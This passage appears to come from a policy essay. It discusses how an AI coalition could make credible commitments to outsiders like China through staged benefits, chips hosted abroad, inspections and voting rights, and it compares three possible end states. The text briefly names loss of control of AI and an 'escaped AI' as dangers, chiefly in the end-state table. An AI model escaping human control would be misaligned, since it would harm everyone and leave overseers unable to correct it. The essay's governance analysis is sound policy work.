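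Katzke and Futerman go further in thinking that no realistic commitment can outweigh what a state stands to gain or lose when its survival is at stake. Patell and Guest are less pessimistic, because China may be unsure whether AI can give anyone decisive power, whether America will get that power, or whether America would misuse it. Partial reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack, and it would need to last only until China caught up or found another source of strength.

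### What the weaker side could enforce

Delivery in stages lets the weaker side stop cooperating as soon as the coalition misses a step. If each stage covers a tenth of what each side has promised, neither can lose much more than a tenth by being cheated. Both need to give up something valuable at every stage, or the result will be another hidden veto. The last stage is the most dangerous, because the coalition has nothing more to gain by keeping its promises. Benefits that continue indefinitely, such as new medicines every year in exchange for continued inspections, avoid a last stage.

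Outsiders with chips on their own soil have something to keep if the agreement collapses. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which American officials and scientists wrote and Baruch used as the basis for his plan, made a similar proposal. It recommended spreading the international authority's reactors and other plants among several countries, so that no state would have a great advantage if the system broke down. An AI coalition could likewise put some shared data centres in China or in neutral countries. Nobody could easily take the chips back, so this would be risky for the coalition but would give the host country a good guarantee.

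The guarantee is weaker if the chips contain a remote off-switch or need American repairs, and it is dangerous if the outsider could use them to train a frontier model by itself. Each host should therefore have enough computing power to deter the coalition from cheating, but not so much that the host could profitably cheat.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging such arrangements by how much the first side to cheat would improve its chance of winning a renewed race. Suppose the agreement gives each side half of a prize worth 1, and a renewed race has a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A coalition that would win 80 per cent of the races without a disaster can expect 0.64 from cheating (0.8 × 0.8), so it cheats. If chips abroad reduced that 80 per cent to 60 per cent, it could expect only 0.48 from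 cheating, less than the 0.5 it gets by keeping the agreement.

Mutual inspection warns outsiders of violations, but they can enforce the agreement only if they can respond in time. If inspectors discover a forbidden six-month training run after two months, China has four months to protest, suspend its own obligations or threaten sabotage. A small country could do little except publicise the violation. Inspection can also harm the weaker side more than the stronger one. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring in 1946 that would have given America enough information without frightening the Soviet government.

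Seats with votes let outsiders object before the coalition changes the rules or withdraws a benefit. They help with ordinary disagreements, as they did for Intelsat's smaller members, but help much less if the agreement is breaking down. Baruch's critics pointed out that if the Soviet Union had openly violated the agreement, its veto would not have stopped other countries from acting outside the UN, including by going to war. A vote in an AI body would be worth more if chips needed the outsiders' cryptographic approval to start a large training run.

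None of these remedies is enough alone. In the invented example, the rival needs about 30 units a year from sources that the coalition cannot cut off. It might get some from chips it already holds, some from benefits that the coalition would hurt itself by stopping, and the rest from its own military strength, including nuclear weapons.

### The charge of hegemony

Many outsiders will suspect that the coalition wants to rule them. Jordan Ryan criticised Amodei's plan in a June 2026 article for the Toda Peace Institute, arguing that an engineered disease or an escaped AI would harm members and outsiders alike. A closed group could not inspect many of the places where such dangers arise, and outsiders would have little reason to obey rules they had not helped to write. He also notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, though weak health systems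 and cyberdefences leave many of them especially exposed.

Ryan would start a process at the UN General Assembly on verifying frontier AI and give the most exposed states a central role in setting standards. A body with wider support than any single coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. He acknowledges that verification is difficult. Talks on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft after a decade of work. His plan might fail for the same reason, since a body without American cooperation cannot control most of the world's frontier AI.

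Governments outside both camps have made similar complaints. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told a BRICS summit in July 2025 that AI must not become the privilege of a few nations. Brazil later joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization, perhaps as much for cheap technology as on principle. India, which stayed out of the NPT, made the same complaint about nuclear weapons. After the country's 1998 nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh, who soon became its foreign minister, called the existing order "nuclear apartheid". India has since signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

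JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a comment by a Harvard law student who supports O'Keefe's plan, warns that excluded countries might build their own chips and form a rival coalition. It recommends admitting countries that could become technologically independent, even if they do not share the founders' values.

#### Is an open door enough?

Amodei can reply to the charge of hegemony because countries that are not natural allies could join his coalition by meeting its standards. An outsider could therefore escape its inferior position by changing its own behaviour.

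Stated standards are little use, however, if existing members can invent new objections. North Macedonia became a candidate to join the European Union in 2005, but Greece blocked its progress for years over the country's name. North Macedonia changed its name in 2019, but France and then Bulgaria held up membership talks for other reasons.

An outsider could look for these signs that an AI coalition is really open:

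- It publishes its standards before countries apply, and admits those that meet them even if Washington dislikes their governments.
- Its founders undergo the same inspections as everyone else.
- A body that no single member controls judges applications and complaints.
- Later members can vote to change the rules.
- It cuts off chips or models only when a state breaks the AI rules, and does not use them in disputes about tariffs.
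- A state that leaves loses future benefits but keeps what it has already paid for.

The American record so far is mixed. Pax Silica has admitted new members quickly, but Washington has relaxed chip controls during trade talks with China and gave its closest allies no say in the June block on Anthropic's models. The founders could reassure outsiders fairly easily by accepting inspections before asking anyone else to.

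### Three possible end states

The settlement might include the whole world, divide it into two blocs that inspect each other, or leave the coalition permanently dominant. The settlement ends the acute risk period only if it provides a reliable way to stop each of the four main dangers.

| Danger | Universal membership | Two blocs under mutual verification | Lasting dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Inspectors watch all frontier developers | Each bloc inspects the other's developers | No outsider can check the coalition's own AI |
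| Catastrophic misuse | Every government polices its own territory | Both blocs also have to police countries that belong to neither | The coalition has to find hidden projects everywhere |
| War | Less likely, unless a strong member leaves | Less likely while both can detect and answer cheating | Most likely before the coalition becomes dominant |
| Seizure of power | The inspectors themselves need oversight | Each bloc limits the other's reach, but its own citizens may still be oppressed | Nobody outside can resist whoever takes over the coalition |

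Universal membership could end the acute period of AI risk if inspectors could stop even the strongest member from training a dangerous model. Enforcing such an agreement would be harder than getting countries to sign it. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. An AI agreement would therefore need a planned response to withdrawal that the other members could carry out before the departing member finished training a dangerous model.

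Two blocs could also end the acute period without trusting each other or sharing a political system. Each would need to detect a dangerous project in time to stop it, and the two would have to act together against terrorists and states outside both blocs. The new US–China dialogue on AI is at most an early step towards this. The arrangement would be fragile, because verification can lapse, as it did with New START, and more efficient training methods might let developers build dangerous models in data centres too small for inspectors to notice.

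Lasting dominance would end the acute risk period only if the coalition could control its own AI, prevent its own leaders from seizing power and find every dangerous project elsewhere. If it failed at any of these tasks, outsiders could not correct the failure. Amodei's fallback of containing China would leave the danger from China's own AI in place.

Two blocs could grow into a universal system if they shared inspectors and admitted other countries on the same terms. A dominant coalition could also open up, but it would have less reason to, because nobody outside could make it share power.
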